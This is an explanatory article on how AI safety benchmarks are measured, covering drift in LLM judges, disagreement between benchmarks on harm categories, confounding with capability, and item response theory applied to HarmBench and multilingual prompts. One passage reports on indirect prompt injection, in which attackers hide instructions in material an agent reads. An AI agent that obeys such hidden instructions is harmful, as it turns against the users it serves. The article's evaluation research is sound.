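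Correlation with human marks, like rank correlation, does not change when a judge raises or lowers every mark by the same amount. The 12 judges in the essay study differed by up to 219 points in their average marks, but their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Rescoring the same essays with both versions works better. Rescoring 20 essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100. If the change in an essay's mark has a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest that Sunkavalli found, the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5. A 19-point shift is less than twice that, so a test with 20 essays will often miss it. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7.

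The sizes of these shifts don't carry over to safety labels. A yes-or-no label changes only when a response crosses the boundary between yes and no, so the number of labels that change depends on how many responses lie close to that boundary.

### Did the model change, or the judge?

When the same judge monitors a product for months, a drop in scores could mean that the product has worsened or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with anchors, here stored responses with fixed human labels.

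1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor. The average difference between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
2. As new responses arrive, a cheap judge scores all of them and the main judge scores a sample, 30% in the main experiments. One process accumulates evidence that quality has fallen.
3. After every fifth response, the main judge rescores an anchor chosen at random. A separate process accumulates evidence that the judge's average difference from the human labels has moved away from the baseline.
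4. If the quality alarm goes off, the team waits for up to 300 more responses to see whether the anchor alarm follows.

A worse product can't affect the anchors, because they are stored responses. A changed judge affects both the anchors and the new scores.

| Quality alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| Yes | No | The product has become worse |
| No | Yes | The judge has changed |
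| Yes | Yes, earlier or within 300 responses | The judge has changed, so the quality alarm is unreliable |
| Yes | Yes, but more than 300 responses later | The product has become worse |

In the fourth row, a real decline in the product can go unnoticed, and the team can check for it only after recalibrating the judge. In the fifth, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the product if the anchors react too slowly. In one simulation with a shorter wait of 50 responses, this mistake occurred in 48 of 60 runs when Li used 50 anchors and checked one after every 20 responses. It never occurred with 200 anchors and a check after every fifth response.

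Li also tested two real changes to the judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash set off the anchor alarm in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. The method never attributed the change to the product, but this was the easier test because the new judge was more lenient and the quality process detects only falling scores. The second change, a stricter scoring prompt, was a harder test because it lowered the scores. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

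### A worked example

Suppose a team monitors privacy violations with 40 anchors, 20 of which people marked as violations. The judge misses two of the violations and wrongly flags two of the harmless anchors. It therefore flags 20 anchors in total, the same number as people did, so the baseline difference is zero. Just after monitoring begins, the supplier replaces the judge with a stricter version, which misses no violations but wrongly flags eight harmless anchors.

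The anchor process works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The test for a stricter judge starts with a stake of 1. A simple version multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the judge wrongly flags an anchor, by 0.5 when it misses a violation, and by 1 otherwise. (Li adjusts the bet size as results come in.) With the old judge, each kind of error occurs in 5% of checks, so the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.

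If the judge has not changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long monitoring lasts. A matching process tests for a more lenient judge, and together the two have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every check gives no such guarantee, and in Li's chatbot data it produced false alarms in 75% of runs.

The new judge wrongly flags an anchor in 20% of checks. At that rate, it makes eight wrong flags in about 40 checks, or 200 responses, which raises the stake to 25.6 (1.5⁸) and sets off the anchor alarm. If the rising violation rate sets off the quality alarm after 120 responses, the anchor alarm follows about 80 responses later, and the team concludes that the judge has changed.

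The process can miss a change of judge if the new judge's errors cancel out. If the new judge also missed eight violations, it would be wrong about 16 anchors instead of four, but its average difference from the human labels would still be zero. Running separate processes for the violations and the harmless anchors would detect this change.

### Changes that the anchors miss

Anchors can reveal a change in a grader only on the kinds of response they include. Suppose five of 200 anchors concern copyright, and a new judge labels all five harmless when the old one flagged them. The average moves by only 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the largest shift that Gemini's replacement produced. The alarm would probably not go off, even though copyright was the category whose labels varied most when researchers reworded a judge's instructions. Li's method combines all topics because a separate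 process for each topic would need many more anchors. A team that reports a privacy score should therefore have enough privacy anchors to test that category on its own.

The Mistral upgrade shows that anchors from the wrong task can be misleading. The new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score, but it still distinguished correct from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor. A team that had tested it only on code would have approved it for scoring proposals.

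Even anchors of the right kind can give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 12.5% of decisions changed on the anchors, compared with 33% on the larger set of proposals. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the larger set.

Anchors also become outdated. A new model may write in a style that none of the stored responses uses, so a team needs to add some of that model's answers, with human labels, and keep the old anchors for continuity. If the codebook gains an exception, people must relabel the affected anchors before the judge receives the new rule. Otherwise the judge may set off the alarm by following the codebook correctly.

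## Comparing the same category across benchmarks

A team with a stable judge can compare its own privacy scores across models. Comparing them with "privacy" scores from another benchmark is harder, because the other team wrote different prompts and graded the answers differently. If both scores measure the same thing, they should at least rank the same models in roughly the same order.

Two benchmarks of the same category can give very different results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* tested 12 models on two benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. Yet four groups of tasks within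 AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office work) ranked the models similarly, with Kendall's coefficients between 0.76 and 0.92.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study separates a benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which is the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. The study covers five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect "fraud" or "privacy" to mean much the same in each. They paired every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 pairings: the five benchmarks as released and 20 new combinations.

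They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" versions whose makers have removed much of the tendency to refuse, and six fine-tuned models, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer.

The last column of the table gives the share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts that each scorer labeled unsafe.

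| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | Compliance that breaks a policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 29% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | A specific and convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
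| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2 6B | Any degree of answer | 97% |

All five percentages describe the same answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also labeled nearly everything unsafe on the other four prompt sets, so its own prompts are not the main reason for the 97%. A scorer like this can't distinguish a cautious model from a permissive one, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this one out when they compared rankings but kept its prompts, graded by the other four scorers.

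### Scorers and prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied between scorers on the same prompt set, and between prompt sets with the same scorer. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets.

The evidence that scorers matter more is weak. Swapping scorers caused more variation for only eight of the 13 models. If each model were equally likely to go either way, eight or more would show this pattern 29% of the time. The study's own test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, gives a p-value of 0.05, but it is one-sided, meaning it looks only for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided version would give about 0.10. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. They also can't tell which part of a scorer is responsible, because the scorers differ in several ways, though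 the experiments that reworded a judge's prompt showed that changing the instructions alone can cause variation.

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold. It may also be partly because the scorer rarely labels anything unsafe, so its rates can vary less.

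The prompts also affected how much the scorers disagreed. They disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, which its designers had selected with an automated toxicity filter. They disagreed least on the prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose designers had looked for requests with specific answers or behaviours that a model could carry out in a single reply.

### Models in the middle

Differences in strictness don't necessarily change the models' order, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each pairing. They excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from this ranking.

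Models at either end of the ranking barely changed position. Gemma 2 always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between first and fourth. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 were less stable, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. One finance model's rank ranged across nine places, while another finance model and a medical model each ranged across six.

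This pattern is partly due to how rankings work. A model in last place can only move up, and models in the middle often have similar rates, so a small change can reorder them. But people choosing between models rarely need a benchmark to rule out one whose refusals have been removed. They are more likely to be comparing models in the middle, where the order depended most on the benchmark.

### What "unsafe" means to each scorer

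Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found four recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a harm works | How people can use surveillance cameras or data breaches to get private information | Whether an explanation is unsafe without usable steps |
| Reflecting on a hypothetical case | How somebody might react if a company collected their travel history without consent | Whether discussing a harmful situation is itself unsafe |
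| Asking in the first person | Ways "I could" use phone calls to get personal details | Whether the user's stated aim matters, or only what the answer contains |
| Sensitive public topics | Questions about race, politics or privacy | Whether a refusal that includes an explanation is safe |

The scorers' definitions suggest that they would disagree on the third example. Suppose a model replies that callers sometimes pretend to be from a bank, and adds that doing so is illegal. This is unsafe under the ForbiddenQuestions definition because the model gave an answer. It might also be unsafe under HarmEval's, since the topic raises an ethical concern. It would probably be safe under JailbreakBench's, which requires specific harmful details for a response to count as unsafe. "Unsafe" could therefore mean that the model engaged with the request, gave an ethically troubling answer, or provided usable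 help.

Three of the four examples involve personal information. In this area, it is often hard to separate explaining how something works from helping someone do it, so a "privacy" score may depend on the scorer more than most other scores do.

### One harm, several benchmarks

To test categories directly, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. Researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits with several methods. For example, if teachers' ratings of courtesy agree closely with their ratings of honesty but not with another test of courtesy, the ratings probably reflect the teachers' general impression of each child.

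In the benchmark study, harm categories are the traits and benchmarks are the methods. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two average rank correlations:

- **Convergent:** how closely different benchmarks agree on the order of the models for the same harm, such as privacy on one benchmark and privacy on another.
- **Discriminant:** how closely one benchmark's order for that harm agrees with its order for other harms, such as privacy and fraud on the same benchmark.

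If the category matters more than the benchmark, the convergent correlation should be higher.

| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
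| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell count the first four categories as meeting the criterion, by small margins. With 13 models, the first seven differences are too small to interpret. Swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings of 13 models lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.995. The margins for adult content, physical harm and economic harm are therefore about the size of one such change or smaller, and the margin for fraud is about five times that size. A single coefficient of 0.84 from 13 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval, but not enough to detect a difference of 0.03, especially when some of the models are modified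 versions of similar base models.

The last three differences are more than ten times larger and all go the same way. They are probably real, though their sizes are uncertain. An interval for one coefficient of 0.29 would run from about −0.3 to 0.7. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two safety measures were unrelated across 18 models, but a quarter of random sets of seven models still produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

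### Noise, prompts or definitions?

A low convergent correlation for privacy may mean that the benchmarks define privacy differently, but noisy scores can also cause it, for example when a benchmark has few privacy prompts. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list this as a general weakness of the 1959 method, since raw correlations mix real disagreement with measurement error.

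The table puts a rough limit on the noise in privacy scores. If R is the share of a score's variance that isn't noise, its expected correlation with any other score is at most √R. Privacy scores correlate at 0.685 with scores for other harms on the same benchmark, so R is at least about 0.47 (0.685²). If R is at that minimum, privacy scores from two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.47 even if they measured exactly the same thing. In this worst case, noise would produce a gap of about 0.21 (0.685 minus 0.47), roughly half the observed gap of 0.395. Splitting each benchmark's privacy prompts into halves and correlating the two rankings would show how much noise there is.

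The remaining gap could come from the prompts or the scorers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so one benchmark's "privacy" prompts may cover stalking while another's cover the handling of medical data. They could use their crossed design to separate the two explanations by scoring all the prompts with the same scorer and comparing the privacy rankings again. If the rankings then agreed, the scorers would be the main cause.

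The high correlations at the top of the table also need care. Fraud rankings agree across benchmarks at 0.842, but a benchmark's fraud ranking also agrees with its rankings for other harms at 0.813. Both figures could mostly reflect a general readiness to comply, which varies enormously in a group that includes three abliterated models. (Even overall refusal may not be one attribute, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues for HarmBench.)

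The benchmark study omits a comparison that Campbell and Fiske proposed, between different traits measured by different methods. An example would be comparing rankings for fraud on one benchmark with rankings for malware on another. If those also correlate at about 0.84, the agreement on fraud is not specific to fraud, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would mean the category has some distinct meaning. This comparison would also be fairer to privacy than comparing it with other categories on the same benchmark, a test that Campbell and Fiske expected most measures to fail. Their minimum requirement was that measurements of the same trait by different methods correlate more highly than measurements of different traits by different methods.

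### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied similar reasoning to many more benchmarks and models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety. They grouped the benchmarks under shared concepts, based largely on what each benchmark's developers said it measured. They removed four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format, then compared the model rankings on the remaining 48.

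Benchmarks for the same capability concept had an average correlation 0.29 higher than benchmarks for the same safety concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models do not explain it.

Desai and colleagues also predicted which individual items a model would pass, using either one underlying trait for each pair of benchmarks or a separate trait for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. For benchmarks that shared a concept, separate traits improved AUC by 0.012 in capability pairs and 0.032 in safety pairs. The improvement was 0.062 between refusal and over-refusal (refusing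 harmless requests), which are supposed to differ. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42.

The two benchmarks in the "privacy" group measure different things. ConfAIde compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings, while PersonalInfoLeak checks whether a model reveals email addresses. A model could judge sensitivity well and still reveal addresses. Neither benchmark tests how a model responds when a user pastes in a club's membership list and asks for one member's phone number.

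"Bias" covers even more varied tests. One measure rewards a model for giving similar predictions to different demographic groups, and another rewards it for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model that always ignored group membership would do well on the first and badly on the second. The system prompt that Desai and colleagues list for the second also tells models to ignore protected characteristics, which discourages the behaviour that measure rewards. Weak correlations between benchmarks in these categories are therefore partly a result of how the researchers grouped them. Desai and colleagues note that many safety concepts may have several dimensions and that low agreement does not make a benchmark badly built.

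### The effect of the method

In a comparison like the one for privacy, scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed far more than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. The average difference in agreement was 0.72, so the test's design mattered much more than the group it concerned.

Desai and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal agree more when they share a concept or when they share a scoring format. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, short answers checked by exact match, and free answers graded by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only LLM judges from everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

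The second result is less persuasive because, in this group, almost all the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge and no other benchmarks do. The main exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SGBench, whose ranking of the models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks. That agrees with the experiments that changed the answer format, but one exception is not enough to separate the effect of the format from that of the concept. More multiple-choice refusal tests, and some reasoning tests graded by an LLM judge, would help.

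### Capability as a rival explanation

Two safety benchmarks can also agree because both reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by combining chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into the single weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (71% of it), then correlating this capability score with each safety score. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 0.79. A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the combined score at about 0.84 (√0.71), so MT-Bench measured capability almost as well.

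Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with BBQ, the stereotype test also used in the scaffolding experiments. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). One item describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong, without giving enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two. This matters because, of the 56 benchmarks, BBQ provided the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that result was accuracy.

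Safety benchmarks in general show a weaker tendency to track capability. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated with capability benchmarks only 0.04 more strongly, on average, than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. This comparison uses the absolute values of the correlations, some of which are negative. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, a model that knows more is scored as less safe. WMDP also counts refusals as wrong answers, so when Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, its refusals were scored as a lack of knowledge.

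*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents resort to harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same ratings to measure alignment, one of their safety areas. How far safety and capability overlap therefore depends partly on how researchers label a benchmark.

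If researchers have a capability score for each model, they can estimate how much two benchmarks' fraud scores agree after controlling for capability. When the fraud scores correlate at r with each other and each correlates at c with capability, the partial correlation is (r − c²) / (1 − c²). If r is 0.80 and c is 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.61, so most of the agreement remains. If c is 0.90 instead, the partial correlation is −0.05, and capability accounts for all of the agreement.

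*Safety, or Just Capability?* made this kind of adjustment for AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts (19 models, interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is better evidence of a shared construct than any of the convergent correlations for fraud or malware, because the two tests use different tasks and capability does not explain the agreement. However, the adjustment covers only what its two knowledge tests measure, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An agent that tries to commit fraud but can't use its tools therefore still gets a good score.

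Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not adjust for capability. Their four standard models are similar in size, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, so readiness to comply is a more likely cause of the high correlations in their study than capability. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons between concepts either, but suggest doing so in future work. Adjusting for capability can also remove real differences in safety if the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training.

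## Testing whether items measure the same thing across models and languages

Researchers test for measurement invariance by using the results on each item to check whether models that are equal on the construct have the same chance of passing that item, regardless of who built the model or which language the item is in. Correlations between benchmarks use only one score per model, so they can't show which items make two "privacy" scores disagree, or whether the items behind a single score measure the same thing.

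Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that Meredith proposed in 1993. A score X is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every group g and every level y of the construct ξ, where F is the distribution of scores. Once an evaluator knows how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests, learning who built it should not change the prediction for any item. If it does, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

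Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance between language models, because developers train them on different data. This could matter on HarmBench, where a quarter of the requests concern copyright. A filter for song lyrics and book passages could add up to 25 points to a model's score without making it refuse any dangerous requests.

### From one parameter to several dimensions

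Before researchers can compare models that are equal on a construct, they have to estimate each model's level on it. Item response theory (IRT) does this by assuming that each result depends on a model's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b. In a safety benchmark, "ability" means the tendency to give safe answers. The simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of a pass as σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time.

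Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give the three-parameter version as

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The discrimination a sets how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The floor c is the chance that the least safe model passes, for example by guessing. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

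| Item | b | a | c | Cautious model (θ = 1) | Permissive model (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| More difficult | 2 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 5% |
| More discriminating | 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| With a floor | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 45% |

A single θ is not enough if models differ in more than one way. Suppose model A has an ability of 1 on dangerous requests and −1 on copyright requests, model B has the reverse, and the test contains equal numbers of both kinds, all with b = 0 and a = 1. The two models get about the same total score, so a one-dimensional analysis puts both at θ = 0 and predicts a 50% chance of passing each item. A multidimensional analysis gives each model two abilities and predicts a 73% chance on the kind of request it handles better and 27% on the other.

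Researchers compare such analyses by how well they predict held-out results. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the analysis gave to the result that occurred. Lower is better. In this example, the analysis with one dimension has a log-loss of 0.69, and the analysis with two dimensions has a log-loss of 0.58.

### Matching before comparing

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups on one item that remains after researchers match the groups on ability (here, overall safety). Without matching, a difference in pass rates may show only that one group is safer overall. In the invented example below, two developers have 20 models each, and an evaluator has sorted each developer's models into a safer and a less safe band.

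| | Developer A's models that pass | Developer B's models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, safer band | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Item 1, less safe band | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Item 1, total | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Item 2, safer band | 9 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Item 2, less safe band | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Item 2, total | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Item 1 has no DIF. Developer A's models pass it more often overall only because more of them are in the safer band. Within each band, the two developers' models pass at the same rate, 80% in the safer band and 40% in the other. Item 2 has DIF, although the two developers' overall pass rates are equal. In both bands, the pass rate for developer A's models is 20 percentage points lower than for developer B's.

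The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio per item. The ratio is 1 for item 1 and 0.375 for item 2, so developer A's models have about three-eighths the odds of passing item 2 that equally safe models from developer B have. The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias, so someone still has to read item 2 and decide whether the difference is related to safety.

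### Is HarmBench one scale?

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied both methods to HarmBench to test whether its score could measure a single attribute, the tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. They used data from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford that includes four datasets of harmful requests. Three of them no longer separate the models, which pass 92% to 94% of the items, compared with 67% on HarmBench, the fourth.

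Two LLM judges had rated every answer on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. This gave a table of pass/fail results for 81 models on 398 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version of IRT to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this for five random splits.

Two of the versions sort the items in advance by HarmBench's own labels. One sorts them into three response types: 199 direct requests, 99 requests that come with a longer passage of context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The other uses the seven harm categories, which include cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

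| Version of IRT | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-parameter | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, with dimensions derived from the data | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per response type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per harm category | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 overstates the evidence against a single dimension. The one-parameter model is the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to the same value, so the two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well. It fitted much worse, which suggests the estimation went wrong. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. They correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the observed result, whereas predicting the average pass rate every time would give 53%.

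The improvement is modest, but three dimensions beat one in all five splits. The result also holds with the one-parameter formula throughout, where separating the response types lowers log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

### What the category names add

Sorting the items by harm category predicts the hidden results barely better than sorting them by response type. The difference of 0.003 is half the standard deviation between splits, and the seven-category version needs 324 more fitted parameters. A model's results on "cybercrime" and "misinformation" therefore seem to measure attributes that are less separate than the names imply. Estimated abilities for the six categories other than copyright mostly correlate with each other at 0.65 to 0.85. Copyright's correlations with them are lower, at 0.34 to 0.64, but copyright is also one of the three response types, so both schemes benefit from separating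 it.

Developers can still use the harm category names to see what the failed requests were about, and a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unshared. Stewart and colleagues also compared harm categories and response types as alternatives, so they would have to fit both in one model to find out whether harm categories add anything within a response type.

The 100 copyright items account for most of the improvement. After removing them, Stewart and colleagues found that separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, though it still fell in every split. They suggest that copyright items behave differently because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, rather than on whether it recognises a harmful request.

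The judges may be another reason the copyright items form a separate dimension. Copyright verdicts changed far more than any others when a researcher reworded a judge's prompt, and HELM uses LLM judges instead of HarmBench's own check for copied text. Rescoring the copyright answers with that check would show how much of the separation comes from grading.

### Items that favour one developer

To test for DIF between developers, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which have similar average pass rates (86.6% and 88.9%). They sorted the models into three ability bands and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to every item. They then simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and set the cut-off at a value that any item would exceed in only 5% of them.

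Thirteen items exceeded the cut-off when the models were matched on overall HarmBench ability, but only one did when they were matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. A second method, based on logistic regression, gave 17 items with the overall matching and two with the separate matching.

The choice of match can create DIF. Suppose one developer's model passes 90% of ordinary requests and 50% of copyright requests, while another's passes 80% of both. If a quarter of the items concern copyright, both models pass 80% overall and count as equally safe, so the first does unexpectedly badly on every copyright item. If the evaluator instead compares the first model with models that also pass half of the copyright items, its results don't look unusual.

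The narrower match can also hide a real difference between developers' models. If a company trains all its models to be relaxed about copyright, that policy lowers their estimated copyright ability, and matching on this ability removes the policy's effect. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike.

Narrower matching also removed a smaller share of the flags than the fall from 13 to one suggests. Under a looser cut-off, which would flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance, the overall match flagged 94 items and the narrower matches flagged 50. When the researchers matched models by harm category, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure still flagged two cybercrime items.

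The audit also compared proprietary models, which passed 77.6% of items, with open-weight models, which passed 50.7%. Despite this large gap, no item was significantly easier for either group after matching under the strict cut-off. An evaluator who looked only at pass rates would have suspected this comparison first.

### One prompt in ten languages

A translation can change an item as much as a new wrapper does. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used IRT in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* to find out whether unsafe answers in other languages come from the model, the language or the individual prompt. They gave 16 models the 315 harmful prompts of the MultiJail benchmark, each in English and nine other languages. Most of the models ran at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each answered every prompt ten times in each language. GPT-5.2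 graded the 1.9 million responses.

Their formula for the probability of a safe answer splits failures into four main parts.

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | What it represents |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety |
| β | The difficulty of the prompt in English |
| γ | The extra difficulty of the language, for all models and prompts |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |

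The formula also includes a discrimination parameter α for each prompt and an adjustment δ for how well each model performs in each language. For English, γ, τ and δ are zero.

For example, suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The model answers safely in English 88% of the time. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the rate there is 82% for a typical prompt and 50% for a prompt with a τ of 1.5. The difference between 82% and 50% is DIF, because it remains after the formula accounts for the model and the language. Including τ raised the formula's AUC, the measure of accuracy that Desai and colleagues used, from 0.888 to 0.940 on results that Zhang and colleagues had held back.

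English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models. In the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali answers. Grok rarely failed to understand the prompts, and correcting for those failures changed these rates by less than one percentage point.

### Choosing the anchors

The data alone can't separate the difficulty of a language from the difficulty of its prompts. If every Swahili τ rose by 1 and Swahili's γ fell by 1, all the predictions would stay the same. Researchers therefore need anchor items, which are prompts they assume are equally difficult in every language apart from the language's general effect, γ.

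Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from the same responses they later analysed. They dropped prompts that got safe answers less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, tested the rest for DIF between English and each other language, and kept the 40 with the least DIF. This is somewhat circular, since a test for DIF already needs the common scale that anchors are meant to provide. They had tried a standard method that repeatedly discards suspicious items, but it left no anchors.

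The researchers tested how far the anchors could be trusted in two ways. First, they used detectors that don't rely on IRT. These still flagged anchors for one type of DIF in an average of three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for other candidates. Second, they simulated results in which they knew which prompts had DIF.

| Simulation in which half of the prompts have DIF | Share of chosen anchors with DIF |
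|---|---|
| Equal numbers become harder and easier | 4% |
| Mix of sizes and directions copied from the real estimates | 27% |
| All become harder | 60% |

In the last case, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. If translation makes most prompts harder for models to refuse, the unchanged prompts are the outliers, and the method discards them. The real estimates suggest a less one-sided mix, with 59% of the gaps positive, but they also depend on the anchors.

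The choice of reference language also matters. When the team replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average.

### A car to warm up

Zhang and colleagues found errors in the benchmark by looking at the largest gaps. One English prompt is about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version is about warming up a car. The Bengali version had a τ of 8.2, among the highest in the study. Another prompt, about drugging somebody's drink, was mistranslated into Chinese as a question about secretly drinking it. An "unsafe" label on either translation is weak evidence of how a model handles car theft or drugging.

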